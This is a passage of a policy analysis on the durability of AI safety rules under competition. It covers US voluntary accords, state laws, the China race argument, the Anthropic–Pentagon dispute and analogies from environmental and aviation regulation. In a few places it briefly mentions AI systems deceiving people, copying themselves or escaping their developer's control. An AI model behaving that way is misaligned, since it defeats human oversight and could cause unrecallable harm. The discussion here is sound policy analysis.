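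Competition with China was one stated reason for leaving the companies to regulate themselves, but money and political alliance are also plausible reasons. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, who signed the pact for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Trump had opposed AI regulation before the donation, so it doesn't prove that anyone bought a policy.

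### Deadlines without penalties

The accord set no deadlines and could easily have faded once the publicity ended. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December, after a meeting with the force, the White House published deadlines. By 31 December each of the six companies is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

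The accord's deadlines make it more demanding, because journalists and rivals can now see whether a company has hired an auditor. But as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the pledges remain voluntary and no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. A company can meet every December deadline by making appointments and publishing a plan. Warner's bill, by contrast, would have given government experts 45 days with the model.

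### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections and take control in January. Three days after AI executives had lunch with Trump, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described them as bracing for a Democratic Congress. A voluntary accord may have appealed to them partly because they could use it to argue against stricter laws in the future.

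Several bills are still pending:

| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan | Require public safety frameworks and preempt state laws on AI development for three years |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar (in negotiation) | Create a duty to prevent catastrophe, allow the government to block unsafe models and override state laws |
| Warner and Brian Schatz | Create an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release |
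| Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Make the Energy Department set up a programme to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control |
| Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Schatz wanted the Senate to deal with AI in the weeks after the election.

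In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but think a federal standard is now possible. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to replace Cruz as its chair. She opposes preempting state laws if the federal standard is too weak, and wants independent testing. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto what passes. In September he called fears about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found neither party united behind a plan. The election therefore makes it much harder to abolish state laws while offering little in return, but only somewhat easier to enact a strong federal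 law.

### Why the state laws are still there

The state laws haven't yet lasted longer than Biden's order, which was in force for 448 days. SB 53 won't reach that age, counted from its signing, until 21 December 2026. But the opposition each rule has faced is a better comparison than its age. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. SB 53 has survived under the same hostile president since it was signed, though his allies in Congress have repeatedly tried to take away the states' power to make such laws.

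Which rules survive depends largely on how many people must agree to undo them. Trump could revoke Biden's order on his own, but SB 53's opponents must win over California's legislature and governor, persuade a court, or get both chambers of Congress to preempt it. Even if California repealed SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws would still apply to large developers from January.

Disagreement in Congress also protects state AI laws. Many Democrats won't preempt them without a strong federal standard, and many Republicans reject such a standard. Neither side can easily pass the bill it wants, so the state laws remain in force. The same deadlock keeps Congress from passing a law that could stop a dangerous release.

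Public worry about AI also makes repeal unattractive to politicians, although few voters are likely to have heard of SB 53. And the laws cost the largest companies little, because those companies had been publishing safety frameworks for years before any state required one. A company that already has the staff and documents gains little by fighting the law, which also requires its smaller rivals to do the same work once they reach $500 million in revenue.

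### Did the laws survive only because they are weak?

The history of the bills supports this objection. Newsom vetoed a bill that required audits and banned unreasonably risky releases, then signed one without either provision. Hochul insisted on removing the same kind of ban from New York's bill. Both final laws kept the paperwork requirements but dropped the provision that could have delayed a product, as the theory of competitive pressure predicts. No American state has had a law in force that could keep a frontier model off the market, so nobody knows whether one would last.

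But the laws' weakness explains how they passed better than why they have lasted. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked strict and lenient state laws alike, and it lost by 98 votes. Mild duties also did not stop some opponents from trying to override the laws. Ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, a lenient law, the White House ordered its task force to challenge state AI laws.

Illinois also fits the objection poorly. Its legislators added a duty to hire auditors, which California had dropped, months after the president threatened states with lawsuits and lost funding, and both parties supported the bill. The accord has since made that duty less of a burden, because the large companies have promised to hire auditors a year before Illinois requires it. However, Illinois will require an annual check on whether a company obeys the law, backed by fines. The accord's auditors instead assess whether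 a company's safety controls work, and the company faces no penalty for ignoring the auditors' findings.

If an auditor reported in 2028 that a leading developer had broken its own safety framework, the Illinois law would face a harder test than any state law on frontier AI has so far. The company would have to change its practices or risk a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than $3 million an hour.

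## Does rivalry between states loosen AI safety rules?

In Washington, opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would give China the lead. In September 2026 President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and added, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes both lines as examples of a wider American belief that the race has already begun. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

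Rivalry also puts more direct pressure on safety rules when armed forces want to use AI for something that a law or a developer forbids. The two kinds of pressure have affected different rules.

### The case for putting the lead first

Someone can accept that advanced AI is dangerous and still support the China argument. If AI can give one country a decisive military advantage, the first country to build it may set the terms for everyone else, including on safety. American rules would protect few people if the most powerful systems were Chinese and followed none of them. A lead also gives a country more room to be cautious, as in the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, so a rule that uses up the lead today could leave less room for caution when the systems are most dangerous.

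Rivalry with China justifies loosening a US safety rule only if four things are true. The rule must delay US AI development by a meaningful amount of time. China must maintain its pace when the United States slows down. A lead of the size at stake must be decisive, and China must be able to use that lead before the United States catches up.

Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says its supporters think every month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He accepts national security as the goal but argues that deregulation doesn't serve it.

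### How much time do rules cost?

The rules now in force slow American developers only a little. SB 53 mostly requires documents that the largest companies were already writing. Trump's voluntary review takes a month at most, and OpenAI's own delay of GPT-6 Astra was about as short.

Abiri goes further and argues that good rules can speed companies up, because clear duties reduce uncertainty about liability. Much of the research he relies on is about environmental law, including a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who found that such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. The comparison with AI is limited because a developer that has to withhold a model has nothing new to sell, while a carmaker that fits cleaner engines can still sell its cars.

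The rules that would do most to slow a dangerous race would also delay AI development significantly, though most existing rules do not. In Gan's model, a shared limit on research makes the takeoff almost four times as long.

### Would China slow down too?

Rendall and his co-authors judge that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. Beijing's intentions are hard to verify and could change quickly, so this judgement alone supports few conclusions.

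But China might slow down without meaning to, because its progress depends partly on American progress. Chinese developers learn from American research, use American-designed chips when they can get them, and sometimes train their models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities this way.

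Suppose the United States leads China by six months and a rule delays American developers by two. The lead would shrink to four months if Chinese progress did not depend on American progress, but only to five if each month of American delay also delayed China by half a month. Nobody knows the true fraction, and it could fall as Chinese laboratories improve.

How much a rule reduces a developer's lead also depends on what it delays. If it delays a model's release, the developer can keep working with the model internally while rivals wait for a chance to copy it. A few weeks of testing before release might therefore shrink the lead only slightly, or even protect it. A rule that stops training has no such benefit, because the leader makes no progress while its rivals catch up with what it has already released.

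### Is a short lead decisive?

Abiri answers that leads disappear too fast to be worth the sacrifice. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures end in early 2025, and systems that score similarly on a benchmark can differ more in practical work. The figures can also support the opposite conclusion, since a country that is only a few months ahead can lose its lead through a delay of a few months.

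Losing first place in AI for a few months matters a great deal only if something happens in those months that the other side can't undo. The usual candidate is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that a small head start becomes an enormous one. Some analysts fear that the resulting system could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence, and so cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent. But Rendall and colleagues also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and that others think spies would soon copy any breakthrough.

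The China argument depends on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. The faster AI improves, the more a few months' lead is worth, but the less time anyone has to check that the system is under control. A country that wins the race with an AI it can't control hasn't gained the advantage it raced for. Anyone who thinks a short lead would be decisive should therefore want strong rules against loss of control, unless they also think control will be easy.

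China would also have to turn a better model into military power before the United States caught up. That takes chips, trained people and changes to weapons and plans, which armed forces usually make slowly. An intelligence explosion might speed this up, so anyone who doubts that one will happen has good reason to doubt that China could exploit a lead of a few months. Fear of such a lead is dangerous even if China couldn't exploit it. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state worried about a disarming first strike may be quick to use its weapons in a crisis.

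Some threats have little to do with which country leads in AI. Abiri expects frontier models to help groups with modest resources through the steps of making a biological weapon, and being ahead of China does not protect against such groups.

The China argument is therefore a weak objection to requiring reports, audits and a month of testing, but a much stronger one to a long halt that only the United States observes. Politicians seldom make that distinction. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws warned that America would lose the race to China without it, although it would have blocked laws on much more than frontier models.

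### China's own rules

China regulates AI products for the public more closely than the United States does, although people who warn about China often assume that its developers are free of regulation. Since March 2022, companies with recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion have had to file details of them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The 2023 rules on generative AI extended this requirement to chatbots and similar services and added a security assessment. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered. Regulators had dropped a blanket licence requirement from the 2023 rules, but in practice companies wait for official approval before opening a chatbot to the public.

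A technical document from February 2024 lists the 31 risks the assessment covers, in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial offences, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers they sample must be acceptable. The document also urged companies to be wary of AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological weapons, but it set no test for those dangers.

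Since September 2025, Chinese providers have also had to label AI-generated content, with a visible mark for users and a hidden one in the file. The EU's equivalent requirements started 11 months later, and California postponed its own.

China's AI rules burden its own companies, so a modest American rule doesn't put only American companies at a disadvantage. But the binding parts of China's rules mostly control content and offer little reassurance about catastrophe. The 2023 rules don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, though a frontier model could first become dangerous at that stage. China addresses the worst dangers mainly through guidance. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons of mass destruction but carries no penalties.

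Chinese laboratories have made some safety commitments. Zhipu signed an international set of frontier safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, jointly pledged, among other things, to test their models for dangers. Moonshot later went further by removing material on cyberattacks from a model's training. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, still gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu safety grades in the D range in December 2025. It graded Meta and xAI, both American, about as low, so weak safety practice isn't unique to China.

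China's newest proposal, published on 16 October 2026, would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licences for new open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

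China's commerce ministry said one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. They could help with that, since a developer can't recall a model once it has published the weights. They would also help China keep its best technology from rivals, and they wouldn't require developers to make models safer for users at home.

### Military use outside the rules

Article 2 of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company operates them. The preamble explains that national security remains each member state's responsibility, and that public international law is a more suitable framework for AI used in lethal force. A military system later used for policing or another civilian purpose comes under the Act.

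The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, already excluded purely military AI. European governments had never agreed to regulate it under the Act, so the recent AI race didn't remove an existing protection.

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is an internal Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before development and again before deployment, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive that review when the military need is urgent.

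The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, and that version was still current in late February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in its agreement with the department. But a secretary of defence can rewrite the directive without Congress's approval, so it has little more formal protection than Biden's AI order had.

### Anthropic refuses two uses

A supplier's contract can set stricter limits than the Pentagon's own. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin describes how the Pentagon and Anthropic, Claude's developer, fell out over those prohibitions in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

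The prohibitions were written rules that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon hadn't objected to the prohibitions in July 2025, when it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

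Hegseth objected that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Thayer (2026) defended this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought it shouldn't reserve control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on. This argument has force, because soldiers need to know that their tools will work and an elected government answers to voters for how it fights. But it supports buying from another supplier, and the Pentagon went much further.

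On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, including work unrelated to defence. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude.

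### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
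| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

Lin found the government's evidence weak. Its whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, who called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat. Two days after writing it, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. That spring, officials were also discussing with Anthropic how to use its new Mythos model. Lin ruled that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. She also blocked the wider bans on federal agencies and contractors, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

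The D.C. Circuit was applying a broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had shown that it couldn't alter or switch off a model already running on Pentagon systems. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon has to be able to upgrade. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that they also took seriously the prospect of an over-restricted model shutting down during an operation.

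Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law for deceptive and subversive acts, not for a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being designated a security threat. This is the most important point in the case for the durability of safety rules, because if the ruling stands, a developer that wants to limit military use risks that designation as well as the loss of the contract.

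On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the legal database Clearinghouse (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

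### Did the limits survive?

Anthropic kept its two limits, but they no longer restrain much of what the Pentagon does. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break that month. On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok to its internal AI portal, where Google's Gemini was already available (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). As of 11 September, it was ready to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Competition between companies therefore made it much easier for the government to avoid one company's limits.

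The dispute does not fully fit the idea that companies keep only promises that cost them little. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and it held to the limits anyway. Yet on 24 February, the day of Amodei's meeting with Hegseth, the company published the policy that ended its general promise to pause. It may have treated the two commitments differently because the military limits lost it customers but did not stop it from building stronger models, whereas a pause would have. Anthropic may fear falling behind more than losing money. Reputation could also explain the difference, because giving in to a public ultimatum would have been far more conspicuous than revising a long policy document.

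Trump and Hegseth complained that a company was trying to dictate to the armed forces. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it cited an active military conflict. As the participants described it, the quarrel had little to do with China. The case is good evidence that military need can override a company's safety rule, but much weaker evidence about the race to build the most powerful AI.

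### A security fear takes two models offline

Security fears can also make a government stricter. On 12 June 2026 the United States issued an export-control order that forced Anthropic to disable Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for all users (Nordqvist, 2026, *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*). The two are versions of the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted so that vetted organisations can use it for cyber defence.

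Ten days earlier, Trump had chosen a voluntary review for new models. But the Commerce Department's control over exports let the government block a model, and the export restriction also applied to customers in America.

The department officially cited national security and said little more. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic still hadn't been told the reason.

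About two weeks after the order, the government let a trusted group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. More than 100 companies and institutions were due to get access. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" on the risks. The commerce department lifted the remaining limits on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala) reports that Anthropic had worked with regulators on its safety systems and added a classifier to block exploitation attempts.

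The officials' actions were consistent with a real concern about hacking. They restored access first to the defenders of critical infrastructure and lifted the order after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. However, the quarrel with the Pentagon suggests that the administration may have been punishing a company it disliked, which is hard to rule out without published reasons for the order.

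Either way, the government kept a frontier model off the market for longer than OpenAI's two-week training pause, a step no state safety law would have authorized. It did so without a new statute or a public justification. The government can therefore use this power quickly in an emergency, but the power is unreliable as a safety rule because developers can't prepare for an unpublished standard and an administration that puts more value on speed can choose not to use it.

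### Which rules does military rivalry affect?

Military rivalry most threatens rules that limit a state's own use of AI. European governments never accepted such limits in the AI Act, and the Pentagon refused to accept them from a supplier. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons at any time.

Rivalry between states mostly leaves in place AI safety rules that don't hinder armed forces. China has kept its content controls and labeling requirements while trying to catch up with the United States, and the Pentagon and its suppliers lose nothing important when chatbots have to identify themselves. SB 53 doesn't hinder the military either, because it exempts lawful federal activity. When politicians cite China to oppose such laws, they are more likely motivated by commercial interests or general opposition to regulation than by military need.

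The rules that rivalry creates limit who can get powerful AI. Examples include the June order, China's draft export controls, and Trump's review of new models for hacking ability. A government has reason to keep these rules while the rivalry lasts, because they protect it from its enemies. They also reduce some catastrophic risks, particularly cyberattacks and weapons made with a stolen or misused model. They do much less to stop a developer or an army from losing control of its own system, because preventing that would require a government to slow down a project it is counting on to stay ahead.

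## Have safety rules in other fields survived competition?

AI safety rules are too new to show how well they hold up over decades. Governments have regulated pollution, aircraft, banks and weapons for much longer, and in each of these fields some company or country could gain by loosening or breaking the rules.

### Most laws outlast the fight over them

Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford, measured how long policies last by studying referendums in American states. He collected more than 800 policies that had passed or failed since 1900 with a vote within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A policy that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably about as popular as one that wins 49.5%, so a lasting difference between the policies that passed and those that failed should come from the outcome of the vote.

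A hundred years after the vote, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Some of the failed policies were in place because campaigners often tried again and won. Passing also raised the chance that a policy was in place 20 and 40 years later by more than 40 percentage points, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

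Freitas-Groff's best explanation is that a referendum draws attention to an issue for a few months, and then most politicians and campaigners move on. He found no evidence that voters warmed to a policy once it was in place, and policies with large effects lasted about as long as minor ones.

This supports the view that safety rules are more durable than they look, since anyone who wants to repeal a law must first get politicians to care about it again. But defeats also tend to last. About 60% of the policies that narrowly failed were still not in effect a century later, so the veto of California's SB 1047 may matter for longer than the bill's supporters hope.

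AI laws may not last as well as the laws in this sample. Policies persisted somewhat less when they continued to attract interest, and AI companies are unlikely to lose interest in laws that govern their main product. Persistence also seemed weaker for taxes and for bills in Congress, where legislators can bargain over the details and a failed proposal often passes later in a milder form. AI laws have many such details, including thresholds, fines and start dates. Freitas-Groff also recorded only whether a policy or a version of it was in place, so a compute threshold would count as having survived even if it no longer covered any dangerous model.

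Few of the referendums concerned a race with a foreign power, either. The best evidence about competition between governments comes from environmental law, where researchers have spent decades testing whether such competition lowers standards.

### Stricter laws, weaker enforcement

Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, reviewed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking, and found that the two conditions for a regulatory race to the bottom rarely hold. In the usual theory, governments relax pollution rules to attract or keep factories. This requires firms to move across borders in response to the rules, and governments to write the rules to influence those moves. When standards did converge, the cause was more often imitation or deliberate agreement.

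Holzinger and Sommerer, in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, counted every change to 17 environmental standards in 24 countries, most of them European, between 1970 and 2005. Of 918 changes, 865 introduced a standard or made one stricter. Of the other 53, 16 only reflected a new way of measuring car exhaust, and the remaining 37, about 4% of all changes, loosened a standard.

That result is less reassuring than it looks, because a country's first standard counted as an increase however weak. Many countries were writing their first environmental laws in those years, as they are now writing their first AI laws. The count also can't show how strict the rules would have been without competition. A government that raised a standard only slightly, for fear of losing factories, counts the same as one that raised it sharply.

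Holzinger and Sommerer suggest that companies and governments preferred common European standards to a race to the bottom. A common standard works like a cartel, since every firm bears the cost and none is put at a disadvantage. The political scientist David Vogel, whose work they discuss, has a simpler explanation: outside a handful of industries, obeying environmental rules has never cost enough to force rich countries to choose between protecting the environment and staying competitive.

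There is more evidence of a race in how governments enforce the rules. American states enforce many federal pollution laws, so a state that wants to please industry can inspect less without changing the law. Early findings conflicted. *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (Woods 2006) found that states adjusted their enforcement of surface-mining rules in response to their regional competitors. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky 2007), which studied air, water and hazardous-waste rules from 1985 to 2000, found that states did react to one another. But in a related paper, Konisky found little evidence of a race to the bottom, even among states whose economies should have made them most vulnerable to one.

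Konisky and Woods later studied a longer record together and reached a different conclusion. *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* examined 35 years of enforcement of mining and air pollution rules. It found robust evidence that, as the theory predicts, states relax enforcement to match laxer competitors more readily than they tighten it to match stricter ones. For mining, the effect was stronger under Republican presidents.

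Enforcement also depends on money. *State of Decline* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Environmental Integrity Project, found that 27 states had cut their environmental agencies' budgets over about 15 years, including a 71% cut in Mississippi. Thirty-one states cut a total of 3,725 agency jobs. Tight budgets or political hostility could explain these cuts as well as competition could, but the effect on enforcement is much the same whatever the cause.

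Counting repealed AI laws could therefore miss most of the damage. AI enforcement is easier to weaken than pollution enforcement was, because so few people do it. Losing ten of the 40 safety staff at the EU's AI Office would matter more than many amendments to the law.

### The California effect

Competition for customers can also push standards up. Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) calls this the California effect, after California set stricter exhaust limits than the rest of the United States and other states then tightened theirs. California was too large a market for carmakers to abandon. Once they had built cleaner cars for it, they had little reason to resist the same standard elsewhere, and a shared standard let them avoid making and licensing several versions.

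Saikawa (2013) found a similar pattern worldwide. Using data on 129 countries over 20 years, she argued that the need to stay competitive as exporters led developing countries to adopt rich countries' car emission standards.

The California effect, in which a large market's rules spread beyond its borders, works mainly on product standards, which govern what a company sells, rather than process standards, which govern how the company makes it. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined what American states spent on reducing pollution of all kinds between 1977 and 1994 and found that California's influence was minor at best. A factory's smoke doesn't travel with its products, so a customer in California has no need to care how clean a factory in Ohio is.

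A national policy on products may raise standards abroad by less than at home. In 2009 Japan began to subsidise buyers of fuel-efficient cars. Ito, Sallee and Smith (2026), in *Global Policy Spillovers*, compared car models sold in the United States that were also sold in Japan with those that weren't. The subsidy improved the fuel economy of the shared models by 8.65% in America, about a third of the 25.2% improvement in Japan. Americans buy more of these cars and drive them further, so roughly three quarters of the resulting cut in carbon emissions still happened in the United States, according to the paper's estimate that allows for rival carmakers' reactions.

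AI models are expensive to train and, as with those cars, a company can sell the same one everywhere, so a behaviour that Europe requires might reach users in Texas at little extra cost. But a company can also switch a filter on in one country and off in another. And many of the most important frontier safety rules are closer to process standards, since they concern how a developer secures its models and uses them internally before release. A company can't easily avoid such rules if the law makes compliance a condition of sale, but customers alone won't enforce them.

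The California effect also depends on the state's legal right to set stricter car standards than the federal government, which requires a federal waiver. In June 2025 President Trump signed three resolutions from Congress cancelling the waivers for California's newer rules on cars and trucks (National Law Review). California challenged them in court. A year later the Environmental Protection Agency tried to send older waivers to Congress, including one from 2009, so that the Senate could cancel them by a simple majority. A federal judge temporarily blocked that attempt in September, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress* (2026). Carmakers had planned their products around California's rules for decades, but the rules were still vulnerable to federal preemption.

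### The Boeing 737 MAX

People often cite aircraft certification as a model for AI regulation because a manufacturer must convince a regulator that a new design is safe before it can carry passengers. This requirement has lasted for generations, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows that competition can make it less effective even while it remains in force.

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a more efficient version of its main short-haul jet. Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, an update of an aircraft first certified in 1967. The Hill's *House report rips Boeing, FAA over mistakes before 737 Max crashes* quotes a congressional investigation that found "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the Airbus. Airlines wanted a plane their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive retraining. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators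 required simulator training.

The Boeing 737 MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on just one of the two sensors that measured the plane's angle to the airflow, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS soon after take-off and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

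Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice in five months, although nobody had repealed a safety rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had long let Boeing employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the regulations. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, took that as proof that the system was broken, since a compliant plane had crashed twice.

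Competition is only part of the explanation. The committee's staff also blamed engineers' mistaken assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, an error a company can make without a rival. But Boeing's wish to avoid retraining came directly from its contest with Airbus, and it gave the company a reason to play down MCAS.

China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later and kept the plane on the ground for 20 months. The FAA took away Boeing's authority to approve individual MAX aircraft for flight, and in December 2020 Congress passed a stricter certification law. After a panel blew out of a MAX in mid-air in January 2024, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 planes a month.

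The 2020 law barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing was going to miss that deadline for two new versions of the MAX, and its chief executive suggested that the company might cancel the larger one. Congress exempted both, but in return it required MAX aircraft to receive other safety improvements to keep flying in the long run. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) puts that requirement into effect.

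The FAA certified the smaller version, the MAX 7, on 3 August 2026 (FAA, 2026) and the MAX 10 on 20 October. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the MAX 10 is the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. Its approval triggered the deadline for the rest of the fleet, which must have the improvements by October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash.

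Boeing has also recovered its authority to approve its own planes. From September 2025, the company and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks, and over eight months the FAA saw similar production quality whichever of them signed. The FAA restored the authority in full in July 2026 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). That comparison is a sensible way to test whether delegation is safe, but Boeing knew the FAA was watching, and the test covered how individual planes were built, whereas MCAS was a design flaw. The FAA says its inspectors will now spend more time looking for risks earlier in production.

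Regulators were able to repair aviation's safety rules because air disasters are visible and limited. Investigators find the cause of a crash within months, and regulators can ground every similar plane. Regulators could respond in the same way to a chatbot that gave dangerous advice, by withdrawing it. But if a model escaped its developer's control and caused a catastrophe, they might not be able to withdraw it.

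### Bank capital

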